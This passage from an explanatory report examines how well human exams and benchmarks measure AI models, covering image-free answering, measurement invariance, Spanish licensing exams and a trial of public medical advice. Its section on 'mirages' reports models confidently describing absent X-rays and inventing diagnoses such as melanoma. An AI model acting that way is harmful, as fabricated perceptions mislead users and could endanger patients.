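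The difference between 0.33 and 0.11 can't be attributed to removing the images, because the two figures come from different exams with different questions, and the nursing and pharmacy questions with images may have been harder for models in other ways. García-Hidalgo and colleagues rule out a causal reading for this reason. Each figure is also based on only 24 questions with images. Twelve closely related configurations answered each question, so their answers are not independent, and the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

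The 71.2 percent also leaves out ten nursing questions with images, because the researchers had no usable results from human candidates for them. The study's totals imply that no configuration got any of the ten right. That is much worse than guessing, so the models may have declined to answer without the image, or something may have gone wrong with the data. Counting the ten as failures would lower the figure to about 50 percent. Either way, the models did much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, so many of the questions with images can be answered without them.

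### MMMU and MMMU-Pro

The best-known multimodal benchmark of this kind, *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), has 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with images such as charts, maps and chemical structures. Its successor, MMMU-Pro, is meant to be harder to answer without using the images. According to the *MMMU-Pro* page on LLM Stats, a score-tracking website, the benchmark's makers filtered out questions that text alone could answer, added more answer options, and created a version in which the question itself appears inside an image.

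Scores on both benchmarks are now high. AI Stats, a website that collects developers' own figures, lists MMMU scores of 84.2 percent for GPT-5 and 86 percent for Qwen 3.6 Plus, from April 2026. For MMMU-Pro, the *MMMU Pro* page from the testing company Vals AI lists 90.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 89.9 percent for Claude Opus 5 as of 1 September 2026. Vals AI no longer tests new models on MMMU-Pro because the scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page lists 89 percent for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

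Even after the filtering, models could answer some MMMU-Pro questions without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models the questions without the images and didn't mention that anything was missing. They did the same with MedXpertQA-MM, a set of specialist-level medical questions, and MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. The table gives accuracy without and then with the images, based on the counts in their paper.

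| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% → 76.0% | 43.9% → 65.5% | 43.8% → 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% → 68.0% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 44.9% → 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% → 81.0% | 37.9% → 77.8% | 32.1% → 68.8% |

Asadi and colleagues divide the score without images by the score with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, they report that models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. This measure exaggerates what the models can do without images, because it counts lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so guessing earns 20 percent. GPT-5.1 kept 67 percent of its score there, but only about 52 percent after subtracting 20 points from both scores:

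(43.9 − 20) / (65.5 − 20) ≈ 0.52

For Gemini 3 Pro, the same calculation gives about 0.31. The paper also claims that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. The counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on two benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, for example, it scored 37.9 percent without images and gained 39.9 points with them. It had the lowest scores of the three models without images and the highest with them, so its lead came entirely from questions where the image helped.

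The researchers then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the models scored between 67.1 and 72.8 percent when given the images. This is good evidence that they use the images, because a model that ignored them and repeated its earlier answers would have got all of these questions wrong.

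The results on MicroVQA were much worse. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63.5 to 22.1 percent and Gemini 3 Pro from 68.8 to 23.2 percent. With five options, these scores are close to guessing, so the images seem to have helped very little on the remaining questions. However, the removal probably also took out many of the easier questions. The removal also doesn't mean that three quarters of each benchmark can be answered without images, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

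### Descriptions of images that are not there

Models often describe images they were not given. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and supplied no images. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions that evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

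When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a scan, heart trace or skin photograph that they hadn't provided, it invented diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal results.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that models invent missing images because of how developers train them. The training data never include a question whose image is missing, so a model gets no practice at pointing this out. If the text predicts the answer almost as well as the text and image together, a model that ignores images makes almost as few training errors as one that uses them, and more data of the same kind would not change this. The paper suggests that the invented images are dramatic because people tend to publish pictures that show something noteworthy.

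The argument applies to some subjects much more than others. Across the paper's ten domains, images raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

Because of mirages, a detailed description of an X-ray is poor evidence that a model used the X-ray. Mirages also make it harder to identify questions that can be answered without an image. Benchmark makers often look for such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. On most types of question, GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction than when the image was missing but the prompt didn't mention it. A question can therefore pass the check and still be answerable without its image.

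### A chest X-ray test without X-rays

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On a private set of test questions, the model beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

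This shows that many of the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions and options. The leading models had not had this special training, so they may not have found the answers the same way. The comparison with radiologists is uneven, since the small model was trained on more than 570,000 questions from the same source. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can read chest X-rays, but the experiment does not measure how well the leading models read them.

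### Reading a whole exam page

Evaluators usually prepare an exam for a model by typing out the text and cropping the figures. *LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also tests models without this help, in an image-only condition where the model gets pictures of whole exam pages and a question number, and has to find the question and its figures. The benchmark has 2,114 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology from Chinese high school papers published in 2026, of which 1,096 contain only text and 1,018 come with cropped images. Comparing these two groups does not show what the images contribute, because the questions are different.

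The benchmark also gives marks for the working. A panel of three models compares each solution with a reference solution and looks for three types of error: misreading the question, making an unsupported assumption and taking an invalid step. If a question is worth V points, the score for the working is

P = V − 3 × (number of error types found)

and the score for the question is

½ × P × (O / V) + ½ × O

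where O is the number of points earned by the final answers. A correct answer to a 5-point question with one type of error in the working earns 3.5 points. On a 12-point question, it earns 10.5. The same error thus costs 30 percent of the marks on the short question but only 12.5 percent on the long one. The panel agreed with two doctoral students about the errors almost as well as the students agreed with each other.

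A separate efficiency measure rewards short answers. It multiplies each correct answer by

1 + 0.15 × ln(4,096 / length in tokens)

so a correct answer of 2,048 tokens counts as 1.10 and one of 8,192 tokens as 0.90. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on this measure in all four subjects.

The table gives accuracy followed by the overall exam score, which combines answers and working. The scores are for questions from March 2026, with typed text and cropped images.

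| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.3 / 90.3 | 86.2 / 87.9 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 90.7 / 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2 / 90.0 | 79.1 / 83.7 | 77.0 / 71.1 | 88.0 / 74.1 |
| GPT-5 | 82.7 / 85.5 | 70.9 / 72.7 | 59.3 / 44.2 | 71.6 / 53.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 / 24.2 | 29.1 / 21.0 | 29.4 / 11.4 | 44.1 / 24.9 |

Images alone cannot explain why scores differ between subjects. About 84 percent of the benchmark's physics questions have images, compared with 20 percent in mathematics, but Gemini 3 Pro did almost as well in physics as in mathematics. It did worse in chemistry, where 55 percent of questions have images. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results in chemistry and biology to the wider range of knowledge required and the number of questions with several parts and images.

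According to the abstract, GPT-5's score falls from 79 to 53 when working and efficiency count together. The source of these figures is unclear, because they do not match GPT-5's subject scores and the formula for the exam score does not include efficiency.

For the image-only test, the researchers chose 50 questions per subject that had awkward layouts, such as a problem that runs over two pages or a figure far from its question. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 60 percent, followed by two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 at 59 percent and Qwen3-VL-235B at 56 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 got 55 percent. The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 50.4 percent in one place and 38 percent in another.

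The paper presents these results as drops of 26 to 38 points from the usual format, but the comparison is unsound because the two sets of scores cover different questions. The "standard" scores are identical to the models' scores on all the mathematics questions, while the image-only scores cover specially chosen questions in four subjects. The results therefore don't show how much reading from the page lowers scores. The types of error do suggest that reading was a large part of the problem. The panel found that Gemini 3 Pro misread the question in 44 cases, compared with only 10 unsupported assumptions and 9 invalid steps.

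One of GPT-5's mistakes shows how this happens. A graph plotted a car's distance divided by time against time. GPT-5 worked out the correct acceleration from it, but then read a speed off the graph as if it plotted speed against time, and chose the wrong option.

Wang and colleagues also tested five of the models on exam papers from June 2025. The models scored 3.0 to 7.0 points higher on these than on the 2026 papers, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of contamination. But GPT-5 scored 4.7 points higher even though its training data ended in September 2024, before the 2025 papers came out, so the older papers may have been easier.

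### How much vision limits scores now

On a mostly written exam, poor vision now costs a leading model very little. In the Spanish medical exam, 24 of 203 questions had images, and the models scored 6.7 points lower on those than on the rest. Even if vision explained the whole gap, it would have lowered the total score by only about 0.8 points:

(24 / 203) × 6.7 ≈ 0.8

Poor vision limits models more when the answer depends on fine detail in a specialist image or when they have to work from a crowded page. The evidence comes from models released between mid-2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking got full marks in mathematics on the Tokyo entrance papers, which it received as images. MMMU-Pro scores near 90 percent also suggest progress. But the MMMU-Pro tests without images covered only models from 2025, so it is unclear how much the newest models' scores depend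 on the images.

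## Does an exam measure the same thing in a model as in a person?

When a medical graduate scores 90 percent on a licensing exam, examiners have a good idea of what the score means, because many people with similar scores have gone on to practise. Examiners have no such experience with models, so a model's score could mean something different, even if the questions were new to it and the evaluators ran the exam fairly.

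Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026, first released in 2025) that nobody should assume an exam result means the same thing for a model as for a person. They recommend that researchers stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead.

### The case against human tests

The argument has four steps:

1. Test makers choose the questions, and learn what the scores mean, from the answers of a particular group of people.
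2. A score has its usual meaning only for that group and for other test takers in whom the questions work the same way.
3. Models do not belong to that group.
4. So before anyone gives a model's score the usual meaning, someone has to show that the questions work the same way in models.

Jeremy Roschelle, a learning researcher at the education organisation Digital Promise, writes in Communications of the ACM that test makers write a large bank of questions, try them out on a sample of students, and keep those that separate stronger students from weaker ones. They also compare results on the new test with other measures of performance. All of this evidence comes from people, so it doesn't guarantee that the test measures the same thing in a model.

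Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

A test designed for people could fail to measure the same ability in a model for two reasons. First, the questions may draw on different abilities. For example, a question that most students have to reason through may require only recall from a model that has read thousands of similar ones. Second, the ability may not exist in models in the form the test makers had in mind, because their idea of it comes from people, who have bodies and live among other people.

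The robot arm example makes the argument look stronger than it is. A robot arm has no pulse, but whether a model has medical knowledge is an open question, and its exam answers are relevant evidence. The argument also shows only that the usual meaning of an exam score needs support. To find out whether a score means something different for a model, researchers have to compare how people and models respond to the same questions.

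### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues use a standard model from measurement theory, in which the score on one item depends on the test taker's ability:

X = α + λ × ξ + ε

Here X is the item score and ξ is the ability, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept α sets the item's baseline score. The loading λ is how much the score rises with ability, and the noise ε covers everything else, such as a lucky guess.

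Measurement invariance is the condition that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of item scores, y is any level of ability and g is the group. In words, once we know someone's ability, knowing which group they belong to tells us nothing more about their likely answers. A mathematics problem written in long English sentences fails this condition if it is harder for people who read English poorly than for equally good mathematicians who read it well.

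Groups can differ in average ability without violating invariance, so the fact that models score much higher than people on an exam is not evidence against it.

Sühr and colleagues' own demonstration uses a personality questionnaire. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when the researchers gave the questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of the variation that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variation in people's answers and about 6 percent in GPT-4's.

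This is weak evidence about exams. The human figure comes from differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's comes from random differences between runs of one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small changes between attempts might not reproduce the human loadings either. GPT-4 also answered 18 of the 60 items identically every time, so the researchers had to leave those items out. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is debatable.

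### Two ways to get the same total

Exam items are usually right or wrong, so test makers often use item response theory, which models the probability of a correct answer. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which compares people with question-answering systems, sets out the simplest version:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Ability θ and difficulty b are on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent.

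Take a person of average ability (θ = 0), an easy item (b = −2) and a hard one (b = 2). The formula gives a probability of 0.88 for the easy item and 0.12 for the hard one. If the answers are otherwise independent, there are four possible results:

| Result | Probability | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.881 × 0.119 ≈ 0.105 | 2 |
| Only the easy item right | 0.881 × 0.881 ≈ 0.78 | 1 |
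| Only the hard item right | 0.119 × 0.119 ≈ 0.014 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 0.119 × 0.881 ≈ 0.105 | 0 |

Under the Rasch model, if two exam items differ in difficulty by four logits, a person who gets only one right is about 55 (e⁴) times as likely to have got the easier one as the harder one. This ratio is the same at every level of ability, so examiners can ignore which item the person got right and use only the total. That justification no longer holds when the test taker does not find the same items hard as people do.

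Suppose an exam has 50 items that people find easy and 50 that they find hard. An average person would get about 44 of the easy items and 6 of the hard ones, scoring 50. A machine that got 6 of the easy items and 44 of the hard ones would also score 50. If the next exam contained only items that people find easy, the person would score about 88 percent and the machine about 12 percent.

An early version of ChatGPT took a chemistry exam repeatedly and on some attempts got every hard question right and every easier one wrong, according to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used*. Ken Hanson and Ben Sorenson measured how far each set of answers departed from the pattern expected of students, which let them detect ChatGPT's answers with almost 100 percent accuracy. Their work dates from 2024, and current models make far fewer mistakes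 on such exams.

To test invariance properly, researchers estimate each item's difficulty separately for the two groups and compare the estimates, as *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) explains. If the estimates are closely correlated and differ little, the items work in much the same way for both groups. An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for equally able members of the other.

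Questions can function differently across languages even when all the test takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English versions of benchmark questions with versions in other languages. An average of 48 percent of the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, showed differential functioning relative to English, as did 32 percent in MMLU. Poor translations could cause some of this, but a single difficulty for each question doesn't describe how models respond in every language.

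### Four Spanish exams

The Spanish study by García-Hidalgo and colleagues compares people and models on professional exams more directly. It used all 839 valid questions, each with four options, from the four exams held in January 2026. It tested 12 configurations. GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 were each run once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that cast the model as an expert.

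GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt had the highest overall accuracy, 94.8 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, about 85 percent. The table gives the best result on each exam among configurations that answered every question. The last column shows the correlation between how hard each question was for candidates and how hard it was for models.

| Exam | Valid questions | Best configuration | Average candidate, on questions answered | Correlation of difficulty |
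|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 99.5% | 67.7% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 220 | 90.9% | 61.7% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 210 | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 98.1% | 65.6% | 0.38 |

The researchers compared how difficult each question was for candidates and for the 12 configurations, using the share of each group that answered it correctly. Across the 828 questions with complete data, the correlation between the two difficulty rankings was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

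All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so those questions tie for easiest and the correlation had to be below 1. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore used a simulation to estimate the correlation to expect if people and models found the same questions hard. They set each question's difficulty from the candidates' results and gave all the simulated models the same advantage in ability, chosen to match the real models' average score. Across 2,000 simulations, the expected correlation was 0.63, and none produced one as low as 0.40.

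The simulation also predicted that about 51 questions would be hard for people (fewer than half of candidates answering correctly) but easy for every configuration. The actual number was 147. More complicated versions of item response theory led to the same conclusion.

Part of the gap may come from similarities between the configurations. Suppose each has a 92 percent chance of answering a question correctly. If their errors are independent, all 12 will get it right 37 percent of the time (0.92¹²), but if they always succeed or fail together, that rises to 92 percent. The real configurations came from two companies, and six were GPT-5.2. The article describes a simulation with a shared difficulty scale and a uniform advantage, but no tendency for related models to make the same mistakes. Leaving this out would make the expected correlation too high and the expected number of perfect results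 too low. The difference between 0.63 and 0.40 is therefore less conclusive than it seems from the 2,000 simulations.

The correlation is fairly robust. It stayed between 0.31 and 0.40 across different sets of configurations, such as only the Claude models or only the best configuration from each company. A comparison between two groups of human candidates would help show how low 0.40 is, but the study doesn't include one.

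Other research has also found only modest agreement. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used the probability that a model assigned to each answer, which can vary even when the model always chooses correctly. The strongest correlations with human difficulty were about 0.33 for the American medical licensing exam and 0.39 for an exam for physician assistants. These results came from fairly small open-weight models, so they are not direct evidence about leading models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a Brazilian study in which ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 exam questions.

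Unlike ChatGPT on the chemistry exam, the Spanish models got every question right in the tenth that candidates found easiest, and averaged 72 percent in the hardest tenth. On every question that at least 80 percent of candidates got right, at least half of the configurations were also right. The simulation gave the same result, so this isn't evidence of a difference between people and models. But it does mean that they differed mostly in which of the harder questions they got wrong.

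The models' wrong answers were also fairly similar to the candidates'. Across 672 errors, the models chose the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7 percent of the time. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33 percent, while picking each as often as candidates who got the question wrong would give 64.9 percent. The models' rate was 1.25 points below that second figure, well within the margin of error.

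García-Hidalgo and colleagues treat this as a null result. It counts against the idea that models' mistakes are entirely unlike people's, but it does not show that models share people's misconceptions, since both may choose the most plausible wrong option. However, the researchers chose the 64.9 percent baseline after seeing the data, and many of the errors came from related models answering the same question.

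The study also looked for construct-irrelevant variance, the psychologist Samuel Messick's term for differences in scores caused by something other than the intended ability. Always choosing the longest option would have answered 34.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A classifier with no medical knowledge, using option length and ten other surface features, got 34.4 percent. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers found no clear sign that the models did better on questions where these cues pointed to the right answer. Even if they had, the cues could not explain scores above 90 percent.

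These findings come from one year's exams and one run of each configuration. Scores were so close to the maximum that the configurations made mistakes on only 160 questions. The correlation was 0.28 on the 150 of these that some configurations got right and others got wrong. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had only totals for the candidates, so they could not compare individual people and models of equal ability, as a formal test of invariance requires. They did not test for contamination. Their funder, Healthcademia, also sells a chatbot, which they tested but left out of the main analysis.

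The study gives moderate evidence that an exam does not work in quite the same way for models as for people. The German medical study also supports this, since the questions that gave models trouble were mostly different from those that troubled students. Neither study shows that the models lack medical knowledge, because a person who had memorised every textbook but had never seen a patient might also find different questions hard than students do.

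### An exam as a sample of tasks

A defender of exam scores can reply that an exam is a sample of tasks, and that a correct answer counts whatever produced it if the claim is only about performance on such tasks. If a pocket calculator gets every sum right on an arithmetic test, we can conclude that it will get other sums right too, without asking whether it has the same ability as a good pupil.

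Measurement theory has a place for this reading. In the model with loadings, an underlying ability causes the answers, which makes it a reflective model. Sühr and colleagues also describe a formative model, in which the items define the quantity instead:

η = τ + Σ γᵢyᵢ + δ

Here each yᵢ is the result on one item, γᵢ is its weight, τ is a constant and δ is the part the items don't explain. An ordinary exam percentage gives every item the same weight and sets τ and δ to zero. The score only summarises how many of the tasks the test taker completed, so nobody has to show that a hidden ability exists.

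The reading supports some common claims about models and not others:

| Claim about a model | Does a task sample support it? |
|---|---|
| It would correctly answer about 95 percent of new questions of the same kind | Yes, if the sample is large and representative, the model has not seen the questions, and the setup stays the same |
| It answers more of these questions correctly than the average candidate | Yes |
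| It is better than another model at such questions | Yes, if the gap is larger than the margin of error |
| It has the clinical reasoning ability that the exam is meant to measure | No, this needs evidence from other kinds of task or about how it reaches its answers |
| It can do what people with the same score can usually do | No, this needs direct tests of those other tasks, or evidence that the score means the same in both |

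The claims in the first three rows are useful. They may be enough for a student who wants practice questions answered, or for a company choosing a model for a medical reference tool. The advice to stop using human tests therefore goes too far, although Sühr and colleagues mostly criticize claims about traits such as intelligence and personality.

Benchmarks, which compare models on a fixed set of tasks, have driven much of the progress in machine learning, and their rankings often hold up on new versions of the tasks. But the rankings have been reliably stable only among models trained on the same data. A person and a model have learned in very different ways, so a model that beats people on one task may not beat them on the next.

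Treating an exam as a sample of tasks also requires deciding what the tasks are a sample of. An exam may be quite a good sample of the questions examiners would set and still represent the profession badly, partly because, as Davis noticed, exams leave out abilities that every candidate has. Messick calls this failure to capture enough of the intended competence "construct underrepresentation."

Someone also has to choose the weights. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so if every question counts equally, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry. Under the task-sample reading, the average still correctly describes the results, but few people would ask for that figure.

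How a model reaches an answer matters again when the tasks change. Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a summary of her 2025 conference talk. Her group gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, simple puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms a coloured grid, and asked them to produce the new grid and state the rule. When the grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time and the models about 70 percent. Some of the models' other rules fitted the puzzle's examples but missed the intended concept.

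Every correct grid earns the same credit, but someone who found the wrong rule is more likely to fail on a new puzzle that uses the same concept. The comparison is imperfect because the rule in a model's explanation may not be the one that produced its answer.

### Testing claims with related measures

People usually want to make the stronger claims, such as that a model is good at clinical or legal reasoning. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes testing these claims with a nomological network, a set of predictions about how an ability relates to other abilities and to performance on particular tasks. Psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955.

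Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, compares it with two other accounts of construct validity. On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition.

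In Messick and Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether evidence supports each conclusion that people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives little guidance on what an ability such as reasoning is. Kane distinguished observable attributes, such as success on a defined set of tasks, from theoretical constructs, and accepted that claims about constructs typically need a network of theory linking the construct to other constructs and to observations.

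Freiesleben's method has four steps:

1. Specify which tasks make up the ability and how it should relate to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that it represents the task and agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for the ability, and test whether it has the expected correlations across many models.
4. Where the results conflict with the predictions, revise the benchmarks or the network.

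*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two checks in the third step. Measures of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they correlate with measures of different abilities (discriminant validity).

Researchers who claim that bar exam questions measure legal reasoning in models might predict that models with high bar scores are also good at finding errors in unfamiliar contracts, and that bar scores are less closely related to how well models remember drug doses. If the scores were just as closely related to remembering drug doses, they would probably reflect something broader than legal reasoning.

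Sühr and colleagues, who also recommend such networks, suggest that benchmarks can correlate because they all reflect the amount of computation that went into training, since larger models with more training tend to do better at almost everything. A new "intelligence" benchmark may agree with older ones only because it reflects computation too. They therefore want claims about humanlike abilities to be supported by strong correlations with indicators of the human trait as well.

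Freiesleben would start from the established theory of human abilities, partly because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word in its human sense. He concedes that models may need a different network. He adds that researchers can easily give the same model many more tests, which psychologists struggle to do with people. But the correlations also require many different models. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 entries, many of which are variants of a few original models, so the number of independent test takers is much smaller than 4,500.

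A failed prediction can also be hard to interpret. In people, reasoning is closely related to working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. One of the tests may be bad, or the two abilities may not be connected in models as they are in people. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. But researchers who always blamed the benchmark would never discover that a theory of human abilities was wrong for models.

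## Do exam scores predict work in the profession?

Licensing boards use written exams to estimate how well candidates will do the job because an exam costs less than watching them work. Exam scores are useful for this partly because candidates have learnt more than the exam tests. A medical graduate who passes has usually also spent years examining patients, working with nurses and learning when to call a senior colleague. A model with the same score has done none of this, so its score may be a weaker guide to how well it would do the job.

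### What a pass predicts about a person

Let K be how far above average a candidate is in the knowledge an exam tests, and let S be how far above average they are in skills it leaves out, such as questioning a client. Both are in standard deviations. If r is the correlation between the two among candidates, the best simple estimate of S is

S = r × K

If the correlation between knowledge and the other skills were 0.5, a candidate two standard deviations above average in knowledge would probably be about one standard deviation above average in the other skills. The correlation exists in people because the same years of training improve both. Developers can train a model on legal or medical text without giving it any practice in the other skills, so a correlation estimated from people doesn't apply to it.

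The formula also leaves out abilities that all candidates share, such as remembering what a client said last week, because S measures only how candidates differ.

Even for people, researchers have trouble checking whether exam scores predict later work, because candidates who fail do not get to practise. Suppose exam scores and quality of work both follow bell curves and would have a correlation of 0.5 among all candidates. If only the top half pass, the correlation among those who pass is about 0.33. A weak correlation among practising doctors therefore doesn't show that the exam fails to keep out unprepared ones. Comparisons between the best models have a similar problem, because their medical exam scores are so close that the differences are little help in predicting which would work best in a hospital.

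Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that professional exams, especially the bar exam, give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard format. Subject knowledge is also what language models are best at, so the exams overstate a model's ability to do the job more than a person's. Their example is analysing the legal consequences of a new technology or court decision, where a model has little earlier text to draw on.

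GPT-4's bar exam results fit this account, since its written work ranked much lower than its multiple-choice answers. But Narayanan and Kapoor argued only for the direction of the error and had no measurements of its size. They wanted researchers to study professionals doing their jobs with AI tools instead of testing professionals against bots.

Researchers have since done both. A model that can do a task alone may still fail to help a person do it. It may also do the task well on most attempts but not reliably enough for anyone to use its work unchecked. The results in medicine show why these are separate matters.

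### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a reader should consider.

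Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios to the models, 60 times per scenario.

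| Model | Alone: names a relevant condition | With a user: mentions a relevant condition | Alone: chooses the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of their final answers and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the model users succeeded, about 47 percent of the control group did.

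The table shows that GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition about 29 percentage points less often in conversation with a user than when it was given the whole scenario. Users then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 31 points less often than the model had mentioned one in the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. In 7 of those, the user supplied more later.

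The models also suggested many wrong conditions. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7 percent were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. In one case, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

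The trial directly tested whether exam questions predict such results. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the set of licensing-style questions, and compared each model's score for each scenario with how well its users did. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users succeeded. Tests with models playing the patients didn't reliably predict how people would do either. The simulated users did better than people, and their results were only weakly correlated with people's.

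This is the best evidence that an exam score can fail to predict a model's usefulness, because it compares the same models on the same medical topics. But with only ten scenarios and three models, a moderate correlation would be hard to detect. The participants were also only imagining an illness, and a person in pain might describe it more fully or follow advice more carefully. The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask for missing details more often, which would help with the first loss but not necessarily with the second.

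### Doctors, and cases that arrive in pieces

Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which doctors gained little or nothing from AI assistance, though they might be expected to gain more than the public because they know which details matter. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who had its help.

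The models were good at the tasks, as their exam scores had suggested, but the doctors gained little because they had trouble telling when to follow a model and when to overrule it. No exam for models measures that skill. Training doctors to use the tools, or changing how the tools present their advice, could therefore matter as much as a better model.

Diagnosing from a finished case description is also easier than most clinical work, in which information arrives gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested six models on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), revealing each case in five steps. All six did worse at every step than in an offline version of the task. The paper concludes that the models stick too closely to the patient's first complaint. Four of the six did worse with every alternative prompt the researchers tried than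 with the plain one.

The six models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the correct answers. A hospital that asked several models for a second opinion would therefore get less protection than it might expect, because the models would often be wrong about the same cases.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models recommended unnecessary care, missed care that patients needed, and changed their advice when the wording of a message changed in medically irrelevant ways. An exam can't reveal this last problem because it gives each question in only one carefully edited version.

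Exam formats can also make models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) followed up a report that AI health advice often underestimated how urgently people needed care. It tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on matched cases in two formats. The models were right 63.6 percent of the time in an exam-style format that constrained their answers, and 70.1 percent of the time when the message read like one from a patient. Part of the study also changed the background instructions, so the format may not explain every difference. Still, the result suggests that real questions are not always harder for a model than exam questions. Both figures are well below the 97 percent or more that leading models score on licensing papers.

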